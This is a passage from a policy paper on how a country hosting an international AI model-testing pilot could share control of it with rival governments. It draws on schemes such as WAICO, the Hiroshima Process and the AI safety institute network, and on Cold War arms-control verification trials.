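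The objection still has some force, because if a group of friendly countries first agrees which technologies to protect and only then invites others to cooperate on safety, the others have reason to suspect that the safety work is also meant to protect those technologies. Open membership solves only part of this problem. A country that joins WAICO now accepts an agreement it did not help write and an organisation with its headquarters in China. The United States has much the same reasons to decline to join WAICO as China has to decline the imagined host's invitation.

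China has accepted Western leadership when it had little to lose. It signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit hosted by a close American ally, and it nominated an expert to advise the International AI Safety Report. It is also discussing AI risks directly with the United States. Neither the declaration nor the report required China to hand over an unreleased model or let foreign engineers watch its tests.

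The host could answer China's public objection by publishing entry conditions that any country can meet and letting a Chinese institute help draft them. China would then find it harder to call the pilot an exclusive group. It might still refuse for fear of exposure, in which case the host would know to change the test rather than the membership rules.

### Four explanations and too few cases

Comparing only these four governments isn't enough to tell the possible reasons for refusing apart. Japan is a democracy, an American ally and part of the chip supply chain that Washington wants to protect, so any of these traits could explain its choices. Russia and China differ from Japan in both political system and alliances. A few other countries combine these traits in ways that make the reasons easier to distinguish. In the table, "no" under WAICO means that the country isn't among the 37 known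 signatories.

| Country | BRICS member | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| South Africa | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Qatar | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oman | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The host cannot reliably predict whether a country will join by looking only at its political system. The UAE and Qatar, monarchies without competitive national elections, signed the San Francisco Declaration with Japan, while two democracies, Brazil and South Africa, founded WAICO with China and Russia. The three Gulf monarchies in the table also made different choices from one another. Political systems may still have an indirect effect, because democracies are more likely to be American allies and may find it easier to trust one another with sensitive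 information.

Alliances better predict what a country will join, especially where commitments are strongest. Japan, Britain, South Korea and Australia all have defence treaties with the United States, and all signed in San Francisco. Looser ties predict much less. The United States has designated Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan major non-NATO allies, a status that mainly eases military trade, yet all three helped found WAICO.

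BRICS members also split, so a host can't assume they will accept or refuse together. Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran signed the WAICO agreement, while India and the UAE joined Pax Silica. India joined in February 2026, on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, had thought India would probably join at some point, but not so quickly.

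The need for chips and investment plausibly explains the choices of the UAE and Qatar, which have money and energy for data centres but depend on foreign chips. It may also explain why Kazakhstan joined both groups, if Kazakhstan hopes for investment from both sides. It doesn't easily explain why Malaysia signed the WAICO agreement, since companies there are building large data centres that rely on American chips. Perhaps Malaysia judged that Washington would not retaliate, or perhaps China offered something worth the risk. The host therefore can't predict much from a country's need for chips unless it also knows whether the supplier would punish that country for joining.

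The effect of the host's identity is harder still to test. All four governments accepted the schemes that ran through the United Nations or UNESCO, whereas neither Pax Silica nor WAICO attracted all four. The neutral hosts may explain the wide participation, but light demands may explain it at least as well. The UN and UNESCO schemes did not require governments to run a test, admit visitors or accept a finding about a particular model. Bletchley asked for equally little, and China signed even though Britain was the host.

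The network of AI safety institutes is the only one of the eight schemes that has run joint tests of the kind the imagined host proposes, and Japan is the only one of the four countries that belongs to it. The other three may dislike demanding schemes, or the network may never have invited them. Public records can't distinguish between an invitation declined in private and no invitation.

Four cases chosen because they differ also can't show how often governments refuse for a given reason. If the UAE stayed out of WAICO to protect its chip supply, that would show the motive can matter, but not how common it is, even within the Gulf. Adding seven or eight comparison countries helps to rule out simple claims, such as that autocracies always side with China. But it doesn't reliably show how much each motive counts, particularly since many of the countries watched one another before deciding.

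Most of these choices were also about whether to sign a declaration, which a government can do without acting on it much. Offers that changed one condition at a time would reveal more about why countries refuse. The host could ask Russia and China to run the same test on a public model, first under the host's leadership and then through a UN body. If they accepted only the UN version, they probably objected to the host. If they accepted both but refused to run the test on unreleased models, they more likely objected to exposing those models.

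## How a scheme built in one country can become a shared one

If other governments refuse to join because they object to the host's leadership, the host can give up some of it while the pilot is running. Japan, Britain, Singapore and China have each sponsored an AI scheme and then opened it to others. They handed over different parts of their schemes, and different countries and companies joined each one.

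### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan started the Hiroshima Process at the G7 summit it hosted in May 2023. By October the G7 leaders had agreed on eleven principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's recommendations include testing for serious risks before release and sharing information about incidents, so it overlaps heavily with the imagined host's pilot. Japan shared the drafting almost from the start, but only with the rest of the G7.

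The G7, by then under Italy's presidency, next needed to find out whether developers were following the code. It turned to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that already collected policy data from its members. In mid-2024, 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire, and the OECD used their comments to revise it before opening the final version in February 2025. Although the work had moved to an international body, the thirteen companies that had promised in advance to complete the questionnaire came from only two countries, seven from Japan and six from the United States.

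Japan kept the scheme's name and its own role as convener of the Friends Group. Then-Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the group in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, most of which had not helped write the principles they were endorsing. The rules required almost nothing of these governments, which didn't have to pass a law, test a model or make their own companies answer the questionnaire. The group's breadth is therefore weak evidence that governments will accept rules written elsewhere.

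Handing the questionnaire to the OECD loosened the scheme's ties to Japan, but that matters mainly to the OECD's member governments. Neither China nor Russia is a member, and the OECD formally ended Russia's membership talks in 2022. An American or Italian official may see the OECD as neutral, but a Russian official probably sees it as Western.

### From a British institute to a testing network

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own that week. Japan followed a few months later. Britain gave other countries an example to copy, and each controlled its own institute. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to connect the institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as its first chair.

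Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not take their own seats in the network, where the EU represents them. Kenya took a seat without having signed. The network now has ten members, counting the EU as one.

The network's name has changed along with its members' politics. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the American one dropped "Safety" that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the technical work and leaves out "safety", a word its members no longer agree on. A host that wants governments with different views of AI risk to join one pilot could name it the same way.

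The network has published three joint testing exercises. The first, in 2024, was the American, British and Singaporean comparison in which differences in software produced different mathematics scores. The second, which Singapore led in 2025, tested whether models stay safe in languages other than English. Participants gave two openly available models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

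The safeguards worked better in some languages than others, and against some harms than others. The participants also compared grades given by people with grades given by another AI model, and the two did not always agree. A government that relied on an automated grader could therefore pass a model that its own citizens would find unsafe. Smaller members also contributed language skills that the leading institute needed. Singapore could not have judged a Kiswahili answer well without help from people who speak the language.

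In the third exercise, on AI agents, Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks, and Britain led the half on cyberattacks. There was no settled method for testing agents, so the participants mainly wanted to learn how to test them and cared less about how particular models scored.

Leadership of the network therefore changes from one exercise to the next, but only among institutes that can run the models, as Adan and colleagues found. Britain also kept its own arrangements with developers, so belonging to the network doesn't entitle Kenya to test an unreleased model that a company has shared with Britain.

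### Singapore's assurance pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, a national pilot open to foreign organisations, began in February 2025 and reported in May. The organisations that submitted AI applications included hospitals, banks and technology companies. Specialist firms tested finished products, such as a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, rather than the underlying models.

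A model that does well on a general safety test may still leave a drug allergy out of a patient's summary. The pilot's organisers concluded that companies should choose tests that fit the setting where people will use the application. They also warned that suitable test data is rarely available ready-made. Testers often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer, and to check AI graders against human judgment.

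These lessons are easy to use in other countries because they are about how to test. A British hospital can follow them without asking its government to recognise anything. In July 2025, Singapore turned the pilot into a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, and kept control of it.

In 2023 Singapore published a mapping, made with the American standards agency, between its AI Verify testing framework and the American framework for managing AI risks. A company that had completed one framework could see which parts of the other it had already covered. This was a small step towards linking the two governments' work. Neither promised to accept the other's results, but a ministry would need such a mapping before it could consider accepting them.

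### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement less than a year later. Xi Jinping presented it as China's answer to a call from the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Of the four sponsors, only China has created a new intergovernmental organisation.

The agreement gives formal authority to a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, adds that any state can join. The Council can also set up working groups and admit non-members as observers, which would let a cautious government attend for a year before deciding whether to sign.

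China kept the headquarters, in Shanghai, and is the depositary, so governments send it their formal acceptances. It also promised some of the first benefits. Xi pledged 5,000 places for AI training in developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If they all went to the other 37 founders, each would get about 27 a year on average.

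Whether the members share control depends on how the Council votes and who pays. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the organisation's aims and seat but not its voting rules or funding, and SESEC's account of the agreement doesn't cover them either. If each of the 38 founders has one vote and a simple majority decides, 20 members could overrule China. If the Council works by consensus, any member can block a decision, including China and small states such as Dominica. Votes in proportion to contributions would probably favour China most. Even under equal voting, members might hesitate to outvote China as the host if it paid for the building and most of the staff.

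The UN's role does little to settle whether WAICO is a neutral host. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, as KBC reports, called WAICO a natural development of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. Klerk.ru describes the organisation as relying on the UN as its central platform, while China Economic Review places it outside the UN system. Both can be true, since WAICO can support UN programmes without answering to the UN. A government that wants a neutral host would get that support without UN oversight.

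It is also too early to count members, because signing an agreement is usually a promise to seek approval at home. Cao and Sun report that China, the first founder to ratify, did so only in November. According to Klerk.ru, the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026.

Many governments sent representatives to Shanghai but did not sign. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, which opened the day after the signing. India's World, a foreign policy magazine, expects no Western or strongly Western-aligned country to join.

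In Africa, where China has lent and built a great deal, only ten countries signed at first. Three more signed two weeks after the ceremony. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's news site, calls the initial ten surprisingly few and suggests that Kenya and Ethiopia had little choice because of their debts to China. That explanation is doubtful, because Angola has borrowed more from China than any other African country and is not among the 37 known signatories.

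SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's people and territory. Their combined population is closer to two-fifths of the world's people, and China alone accounts for more than 40 percent of that. SESEC also points out that most members have limited technical capabilities. This could leave China to write most of the technical proposals, whatever the voting rule.

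This would matter most for technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising them among WAICO's main functions. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, considers becoming the country that sets the world's AI norms a considerable achievement. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or spread Chinese standards.

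Iran, which signed after the ceremony, may provide an early sign of shared control. At WAICO's first summit, it proposed a department for AI ethics. An Iranian official said some members liked the idea, according to a Mehr news agency report carried by Tehran Times. If the Council creates the department, a latecomer will have changed the organisation. The evidence of shared control would be stronger if the members adopted something that China had opposed.

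### When companies join and governments don't

Companies have taken part in two of these schemes without their governments sharing control. An American company that answers the OECD's questionnaire tells the public how it manages risk, but its answers don't commit the American government to do anything about them. A foreign firm in Singapore's pilot can change its product the day after the test, and its home regulator may never hear about the test.

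A government can also join a scheme without its companies taking part. A country in the Friends Group may have no company that answers the questionnaire, and developers in a WAICO member country don't have to follow a standard just because their government signed the founding agreement.

Sometimes a company joins an international effort that its government has declined to join. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments on frontier AI safety. They included China's Zhipu AI, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement at the same meeting. Two Emirati organisations also made the commitments, and the UAE's government signed the statement.

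The imagined host should list participating developers separately from participating governments. If a Chinese developer submits a model to the host's institute, the host learns about that model and the developer may fix it, which is useful even if the Chinese government stays out. But no Chinese authority has promised to act if the fix fails, and the government could order the developer to stop participating. The developer also can't provide incident reports from Chinese hospitals or power companies. The host needs the government's participation, or at least its permission, to get those reports.

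Companies that have taken part in a scheme can also make it easier for their governments to join. If three Japanese developers have taken the test and found that it delayed them by ten days instead of the six weeks they had feared, Japan's ministry can ask them about it. The ministry would probably trust their account of the delay more than the host country's, but it should be more cautious about their view of whether the test was strict enough, since they benefit from an easy one.

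### Six steps towards shared ownership

The four cases suggest six steps for a host that wants to share its pilot. It can write the protocol with others, move the secretariat, divide the scheme into separate modules, arrange for governments to recognise one another's results, help partners build testing capacity, and set a rule for revising the scheme when new members join. No sponsor has taken all six steps, and no government in these schemes yet accepts another's test result in place of its own.

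The decision rule shows how the steps could add up. Suppose a government with a small testing team values the findings at 10. It could get half of that value by joining and 30 percent by reading the reports. The host offers no material benefits and no influence, and exposure and status reduce the value of joining by 2 and 3. Joining is worth 5 − 2 − 3 = 0, compared with 3 for reading. The table adds the steps one at a time, again with invented numbers.

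| Step added | What changes | Joining | Reading |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 0 | 3 |
| Shared drafting | V rises from 0 to 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Secretariat outside the host country | D falls from 3 to 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Separate modules | X falls from 2 to 0.5, w falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mutual recognition | M rises from 0 to 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Help with testing | w rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 6 | 3 |
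| Revision rule | V rises from 1 to 2 | 7 | 3 |

Mutual recognition appears decisive only because of the order in which the host took the steps. If the host had helped with testing straight after moving the secretariat, raising w from 0.5 to 0.7, joining would have been worth 7 + 1 − 2 − 1.5 = 4.5, and the government would have joined without modules or mutual recognition. A host should therefore ask each government what is keeping it out before working through the whole list.

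#### Shared drafting of the protocol

Suppose the imagined host has run the pilot alone for a year. It publishes what went wrong as well as the results, and invites Japan, the UAE, Russia and China to send two drafters each to write the protocol for the second year. It should say at the outset which parts the drafters can change, because they will soon notice if the host has already decided what counts as a dangerous capability and wants advice only on the reporting form.

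The G7 needed about five months to agree on the Hiroshima code, and its members already trusted one another. Five governments from rival groups would probably need longer, and could still be negotiating when the second year ends. They could limit negotiations to four months, after which the agreed parts take effect and the disputed parts become optional. If China wanted the register to include political content and Japan did not, China could record it in an extra field that Japan left blank.

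The drafters should also keep some of the first year's tasks unchanged. Otherwise nobody could tell whether models had become safer or the test had become easier.

#### A secretariat that other governments accept

The secretariat calls the meetings, keeps the records and prepares the reports. Writing the first draft of a report gives it a lot of influence over the conclusions. Moving the secretariat to an international body helps only if the invited governments belong to that body. Japan belongs to the OECD, but Russia and China do not. A UN agency would include all three, although it might have few people who understand model testing.

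Having countries take turns running a scheme avoids the search for a neutral body, but it works badly in a short trial. If five governments shared a two-year pilot this way, each would have less than five months, and staff would spend much of that time learning the job. It is more practical to divide the work by subject, as the testing network did in its exercise on agents. The host could keep the office that runs the test while another country runs the register.

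Kenya would be a plausible place to keep the register, since it belongs to both WAICO and the testing network, and Nairobi already hosts a UN headquarters. The register would need money and secure computers, and the partners should share the cost. If the country that built the scheme paid for everything, the others might reasonably think that it still controlled the register and had changed only its location.

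#### Modules that countries can adopt separately

A government that objects to one part of the pilot should be able to join the rest. The host could divide the pilot into four separate modules: the register, the test on public models, the test on unreleased models, and the duty to act on a failed test. The UAE might begin with the register, which its rules lack. Japan might add the test on public models but decide for itself when a developer can release a new model.

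Modules make it easy for a government to adopt only the least demanding part and advertise itself as a full member. The Friends Group shows that many countries will join a scheme when membership commits them to little. The host should publish which modules each government has adopted and count members separately for each module. Having ten countries in the register and two in the test on unreleased models is a useful result, but calling this "a twelve-country testing pilot" would be misleading.

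Some modules also depend on others. A country can't sensibly promise to act on failed tests if it has no access to anyone's results. The protocol should state these dependencies so that a government knows what it is committing to.

#### Mutual recognition of results

Recognition works best if governments start by accepting one another's measurements and let each country decide whether the results are acceptable. Japan could accept the host's finding that a model broke into 12 of 40 simulated networks, then decide under its own guidance whether that is too many. This saves the developer a second test without giving the host authority over a release in Japan.

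Before accepting each other's measurements, the two institutes should test the same public model and compare scores. Suppose they agree to recognise each other's results only if the scores differ by no more than two percentage points. In the 2024 mathematics exercise, the American and British institutes would have passed, with a gap of 1.6 points. The Singaporean and American institutes would have failed with a gap of 6.5, then passed once they had found the cause and the gap had shrunk to 0.2. The right tolerance depends on the test, and two points may be too strict when an agent succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next.

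The institutes should also repeat a random sample of each other's tests every year, perhaps one in ten, since software and staff change. Recognition has to be mutual. If Japan must accept the host's scores while the host repeats every Japanese test, Japan is a junior partner and again suffers the loss of status that shared ownership was meant to remove.

#### Help with testing capacity

A country that can't run a test has to trust the results, however many votes it has. In the network's exercise on agents, Kenya showed that a member can write valuable tasks without running a model. The host could build on this by lending computing power, sharing the test software and sending two engineers to work in a partner's institute for several months.

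General AI training is less useful for this purpose. Twenty-seven places a year could staff a small testing institute if the trainees learned to evaluate models. Teaching them to use a chatbot in a tax office would also benefit the country, but would leave it relying on others' tests.

The host should judge its help by whether the partner can later work alone. For example, it could plant an error in a set of practice results and see whether the partner's team finds it. Engineers trained at only one institute may pick up its blind spots, so partners should spend time with at least two. Export controls and sanctions would limit much of this help for China and Russia.

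#### A rule for newcomers

Governments that join late should be able to change the scheme, but not to reopen every decision each time one joins. The partners could review the protocol once a year and let each government vote on the modules it has adopted. A country that only keeps the register would then have no vote on how the others test unreleased models.

The voting rule needs care, because the founders may be able to ignore newcomers even if each government has one vote. Suppose three founders admit two more governments, and any change needs two-thirds of the votes. Four of the five must agree, so the protocol the founders wrote stays in place unless at least two of them support the newcomers' changes.

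An expiry date would reverse this. If the protocol lapses each year unless two-thirds vote to renew it, the three founders need at least one newcomer's vote, which gives them a reason to offer that government something. The danger is that nobody gets four votes and the shared test ends. The partners could agree in advance that any country could then keep using the old version as a national test, but that no one could present its results as joint findings.

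## Trials that rivals held before arms-control agreements

Rival governments have not yet tested anything sensitive together under any of these AI schemes. Arms control offers older evidence on whether they can, and on whether a trial helps them reach an agreement. In the last years of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions, and countries from both blocs inspected their own chemical plants and compared what they learned.

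### Two nuclear explosions in 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it for years because they disagreed about how to check the size of an explosion. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats settle the disagreement.

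The Americans preferred CORRTEX, in which engineers run a cable down a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The Soviets preferred seismic methods, which estimate the explosion's power from shaking recorded far away. These estimates depend on the local rock, but they don't require a country to let foreign engineers near its weapons.

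At the Washington summit of December 1987, the two governments agreed to try the methods together, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). Each country would explode one bomb at its own test site with the other's scientists present. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show American crews loading 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment in July 1988 for the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk.

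The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August. Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever* recounts that seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists watched from the control room, where the director of the Los Alamos laboratory worried that the bomb might fizzle in front of them. The second followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both teams brought their own equipment to both sites, so they could compare methods on the same explosion without relying on each other's readings.

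The White House announced its verdict on the day of the second explosion. Its statement (Reagan Library, 1988) called CORRTEX "our preferred method", claimed that the experiments had shown it to be effective, and argued that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use. The speed of the verdict suggests that the United States wanted the trial to persuade as well as to inform. This did less harm than it might have because the two governments ran the trial jointly, so Soviet scientists had their own measurements and could check the American claim.

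The two governments then agreed on a verification protocol that allowed both kinds of measurement, and the treaty took effect in 1990. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, credits the experiment with making the protocol, and therefore ratification, possible.

### Sharing seismic data for two decades

A ban on all nuclear tests would need a worldwide network that could tell a small explosion from an earthquake. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. Any member of the conference could take part, and other countries could ask to, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1989). By 1991 experts from 32 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Japan, India, Pakistan and Iran, had presented national work to the group,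 according to its report to the Conference on Disarmament.

The group ran three large trials. In the first, in 1984, countries mainly exchanged summaries, such as when a wave reached a station and how strong it was (Console, in *The GSE Story*, calls these "level I" data). In the second, which the experts planned from 1987 and ran at full scale in 1991, countries also exchanged waveforms, the full recordings of how the ground moved. Scientists in other countries could then interpret the signal themselves instead of accepting the station's interpretation.

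The third trial began on 1 January 1995 and ran continuously for five years. North and Stead report that its prototype data centre collected data from more than 200 facilities, including some that monitored sound in the oceans and the atmosphere and others that detected radioactive material. On 20 February 2000 the test-ban organisation's own data centre in Vienna took over the work.

The seismologists in these trials began by sharing data that revealed little and moved on to full recordings after years of working together. The American, British and Singaporean AI institutes shared logs in 2024. Rival institutes that don't yet trust one another enough to do the same could start by sharing scores on public models and decide later how much of their logs to share.

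For most of this period, governments were not negotiating a test ban. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Ninetieth Plenary Meeting* (1989), Japan's ambassador, Mr Yamada, praised the experts' groundwork and asked the other delegations to begin substantive work on a ban. The delegations still could not agree on a mandate for a committee. Serious negotiations began only in 1994, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. The treaty has not yet entered into force, although its monitoring system is operating.

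The trials therefore gave the negotiators a monitoring system that already partly worked, though they didn't create the political will for a ban. Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four monitoring technologies, largely because of the expert group. The other three had no similar history of international trials, which suggests that the trials helped. But seismology also had a head start, since scientists had long shared earthquake records for their own purposes.

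### Chemical plants and a shared draft

The trial inspections held during the chemical weapons talks are the closest historical case of parallel pilots. Negotiators wanted to ban the production of chemical weapons, which meant checking private factories that make ordinary products from some of the same ingredients. They had been working on a draft treaty, known as the rolling text, since 1984, but few countries had experience with international inspections of their chemical industry.

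According to Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), the Netherlands and Australia had already tried out some inspections when the Soviet Union formally proposed broader experiments in February 1988. A committee of the conference wrote guidelines that year to help countries prepare scenarios and choose procedures. Each government then picked a plant at home and inspected it with its own people.

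A chronology printed with Kamal (1989), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, records a progress meeting on 7 December 1988. Fourteen delegations reported, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and both German states, though most were still preparing. The Soviet trial took place on 27 December at a plant in Dzerzhinsk. By the end of 1989, eighteen countries had submitted results, including Brazil and four Warsaw Pact members.

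#### One day in a West German factory

In a trial that West Germany reported to the Conference on Disarmament (1989), government experts stood in for the future international inspectorate. They chose a unit that made about thirty products, one of which was on the draft treaty's second list, for chemicals with civilian uses that could also contribute to weapons.

The inspectors first visited on 24 January 1989 to agree with the managers on what the inspectors would see. The company would disclose its production figures but keep them locked up on its own premises. The inspectors would not look at temperatures, pressures or additives, because these trade secrets didn't help to verify anything.

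On 9 February five inspectors returned for one day. They took samples, watched three laboratories analyse them, and measured the contents of a storage tank. They compared the company's declared output with its purchase records, sales lists and weight cards, on which the managers had covered the names of suppliers and customers. They then mixed the samples and tested for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. The legitimate samples contained none of these, so a trace of any would have suggested a banned substance. The inspectors found none, and the declared quantities were correct within the margin of error.

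The report acknowledged that the unit could switch to another product within a week and that the company could have made the listed chemical in a different building. The inspectors found the records convincing because falsifying them would have meant altering many connected documents in a large business, but they warned that this reasoning would not hold for a small firm. According to Bernauer, West German industry was also unusually well prepared because the Western European Union had carried out similar inspections there since 1956. Like the richer test sites in China's policy experiments, West German industry probably made the scheme look easier than it would be elsewhere.

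#### Making national results comparable

The common format came mainly from the draft treaty, which already listed what a plant had to declare and included a model agreement for setting the terms of an inspection. West Germany used both in its trial. Countries that worked from the same declaration and model agreement could compare the problems they had. If several had struggled with the same clause, the clause was probably flawed, whereas a problem in only one country more likely came from the plant or the national law.

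When negotiators discussed the results in Geneva, they learned that the model agreement needed work for plants that make many products, because inspectors found it hard to decide which pipes and tanks were used for the listed chemical. They also learned that checking records might reduce the need for samples. The UN's twelve-page final report, *National trial inspections* (1989), contains the committee's findings.

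West Germany recorded its results on a short form it had developed for its own trial, and Bernauer notes that the trials suggested a possible need for guidelines on evaluating findings and writing inspection reports. Countries could therefore compare problems more easily than results. The imagined host's partners could do better by agreeing on the fields of an incident report before they start, but they should expect to find in the first year that some fields don't work.

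#### From home trials to joint ones

Some governments went on to more sensitive trials. Britain practised challenge inspections at its own military sites, including stores of conventional ammunition. A country can demand such an inspection when it suspects a violation. The Soviet Union proposed that each country volunteer one factory for an international team to inspect. The United States at first wanted more national trials before any international ones, but later preferred joint experiments on questions defined in advance.

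New countries also joined, with Egypt and Yugoslavia submitting trial reports that appear in the Conference on Disarmament's documents from 1990. By early 1991, Britain and Germany had reported to the Conference on two joint practice challenge inspections. Trials at home did not prevent later joint work, and may have made it easier by showing companies and ministries what an inspection involved.

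The trials couldn't resolve every objection. Kamal, then Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, wrote that many developing countries feared a treaty that divided states into responsible and irresponsible ones. They also worried that rich countries would restrict their access to ordinary chemical technology and take too many seats on the treaty's executive council. A well-run inspection in Dzerzhinsk or West Germany was irrelevant to these concerns. The imagined host would have the same problem if it responded to a complaint about voting rights with better test results.

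The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* reports that by mid-June 1999 its inspectors had carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 countries, 120 of them at commercial plants. But the United States, which had held its own trial inspection a decade earlier, had still not declared its relevant industrial plants and was in breach of the treaty. Congress had taken until October 1998 to pass the necessary law, and government agencies then argued over who should carry it out. The trial had tested what inspectors could do in a factory, not the politics in Washington that caused the delay.

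### A transport plane over Hungary

President Eisenhower suggested in 1955 that the superpowers let each other photograph their territory from the air. President George Bush revived the idea in May 1989 for all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and NATO set out its terms that December, as NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies* recounts. Negotiations were due to open in Ottawa in February 1990.

Canada and Hungary, which belonged to opposing alliances, held a trial flight before foreign ministers from 23 countries met in Ottawa on 12 February 1990. On 6 January, a Canadian C-130 Hercules transport plane (Spencer, *Opening the Sky*, 1990) flew across Hungary. The flight gave a NATO crew and Warsaw Pact controllers a chance to work out routes, advance notice and safety. The Canadian government published its account, *Open skies* (External Affairs and International Trade Canada, 1990), on 1 February.

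Specialists used Hungary's return flight over Canada on 16 January 1992 to test remote-sensing equipment. Twenty-five countries signed the Open Skies treaty on 24 March (Government of Canada, *Treaty on Open Skies*, 2010). It entered into force nearly ten years later, on 1 January 2002 (UNIDIR, *Open Skies*). The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

This trial is weak evidence about hostile states, because Hungary was abandoning communist rule in January 1990 and wanted better relations with the West. Neither country had superpower secrets to protect on its own soil. But the choice of partners was clever, because two smaller members of rival alliances could show that the procedure was practical before Washington or Moscow had to open its airspace. The host of an AI pilot could likewise begin with two countries that belong to different groups but have little quarrel with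 each other.

### Practice visits and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no system for checking compliance. Negotiators spent more than six years trying to add one through a protocol, and over fifty states regularly attended the talks. During the 1990s, Britain and several other governments held practice visits at biological sites to find out what inspectors could learn without taking trade secrets.

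In spring 2001 the chairman, Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text. According to NTI, governments would declare the facilities most easily misused, accept randomly selected visits to check the declarations, and allow investigations of suspected violations. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen 2001) reports that the May session ended with applause. A month later, *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* (Sims 2001) judged most of the fifty or so active governments broadly ready to conclude a protocol that year.

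The United States rejected the text in July, arguing that the draft would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). According to Dando and Whitby, Ambassador Mahley, who had delivered the American statement, later said that Washington was also worried because many countries had treated the chemical convention as a model for the protocol.

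Some delegations wanted to go on without the United States, but Tóth saw no point in a protocol that left out one of the world's largest biotechnology industries (NTI). The session ended on 18 August without agreement even on a final report (Rissanen 2001, *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*). At a review conference later that year, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate.

Mahley's objection had some substance. Inspectors can check a chemical factory by comparing the ingredients that enter with the products that leave. The same comparison proves much less in biology, because a biologist can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample. Practice visits could help to design rules for protecting secrets, but they couldn't make biology as easy to check as chemistry. They also hadn't persuaded the one government whose refusal could end the talks. Some supporters of the protocol suggested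 using Tóth's text for joint practice trials to build a common base of experience, which implies that the earlier visits had not built one.

### Did the trials cause the agreements?

A sceptic can argue that leaders hold trials once they have decided to agree, and that the trials are then credited with agreements they did not cause. The dates give this argument some support.

| Trial | Political step before it | Agreement signed | In force |
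|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions, 1988 | Summit agreed on the experiment in 1987 | 1974, protocol in 1990 | 1990 |
| Seismic data, from 1984 | Mandate to study data exchange in 1976 | 1996 | No |
| Chemical plants, mainly 1988–89 | Joint draft treaty from 1984 | 1993 | 1997 |
| Flight over Hungary, 1990 | American proposal and NATO terms in 1989 | 1992 | 2002 |
| Biological sites, 1990s | Studies, then talks on a protocol | None | No |

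The flight over Hungary fits the sceptic's account best, because the American proposal and NATO's terms both came before it. In *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greco (1991) attributes the new momentum in the chemical talks to the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war and to better relations between Washington and Moscow. Governments can also reach an agreement without a joint trial. According to Smithson, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was the first disarmament agreement with routine inspections, and the superpowers began inspecting each other under it only in 1988.

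The seismic trials do not fit the sceptic's account well. Rivals ran the first two when they were not negotiating a test ban and had not decided to sign one. Hostile states can therefore hold a trial before their leaders have agreed on its political purpose, at least when the data are not very sensitive. The treaty came years later, so a host that starts this early needs patience and steady funding.

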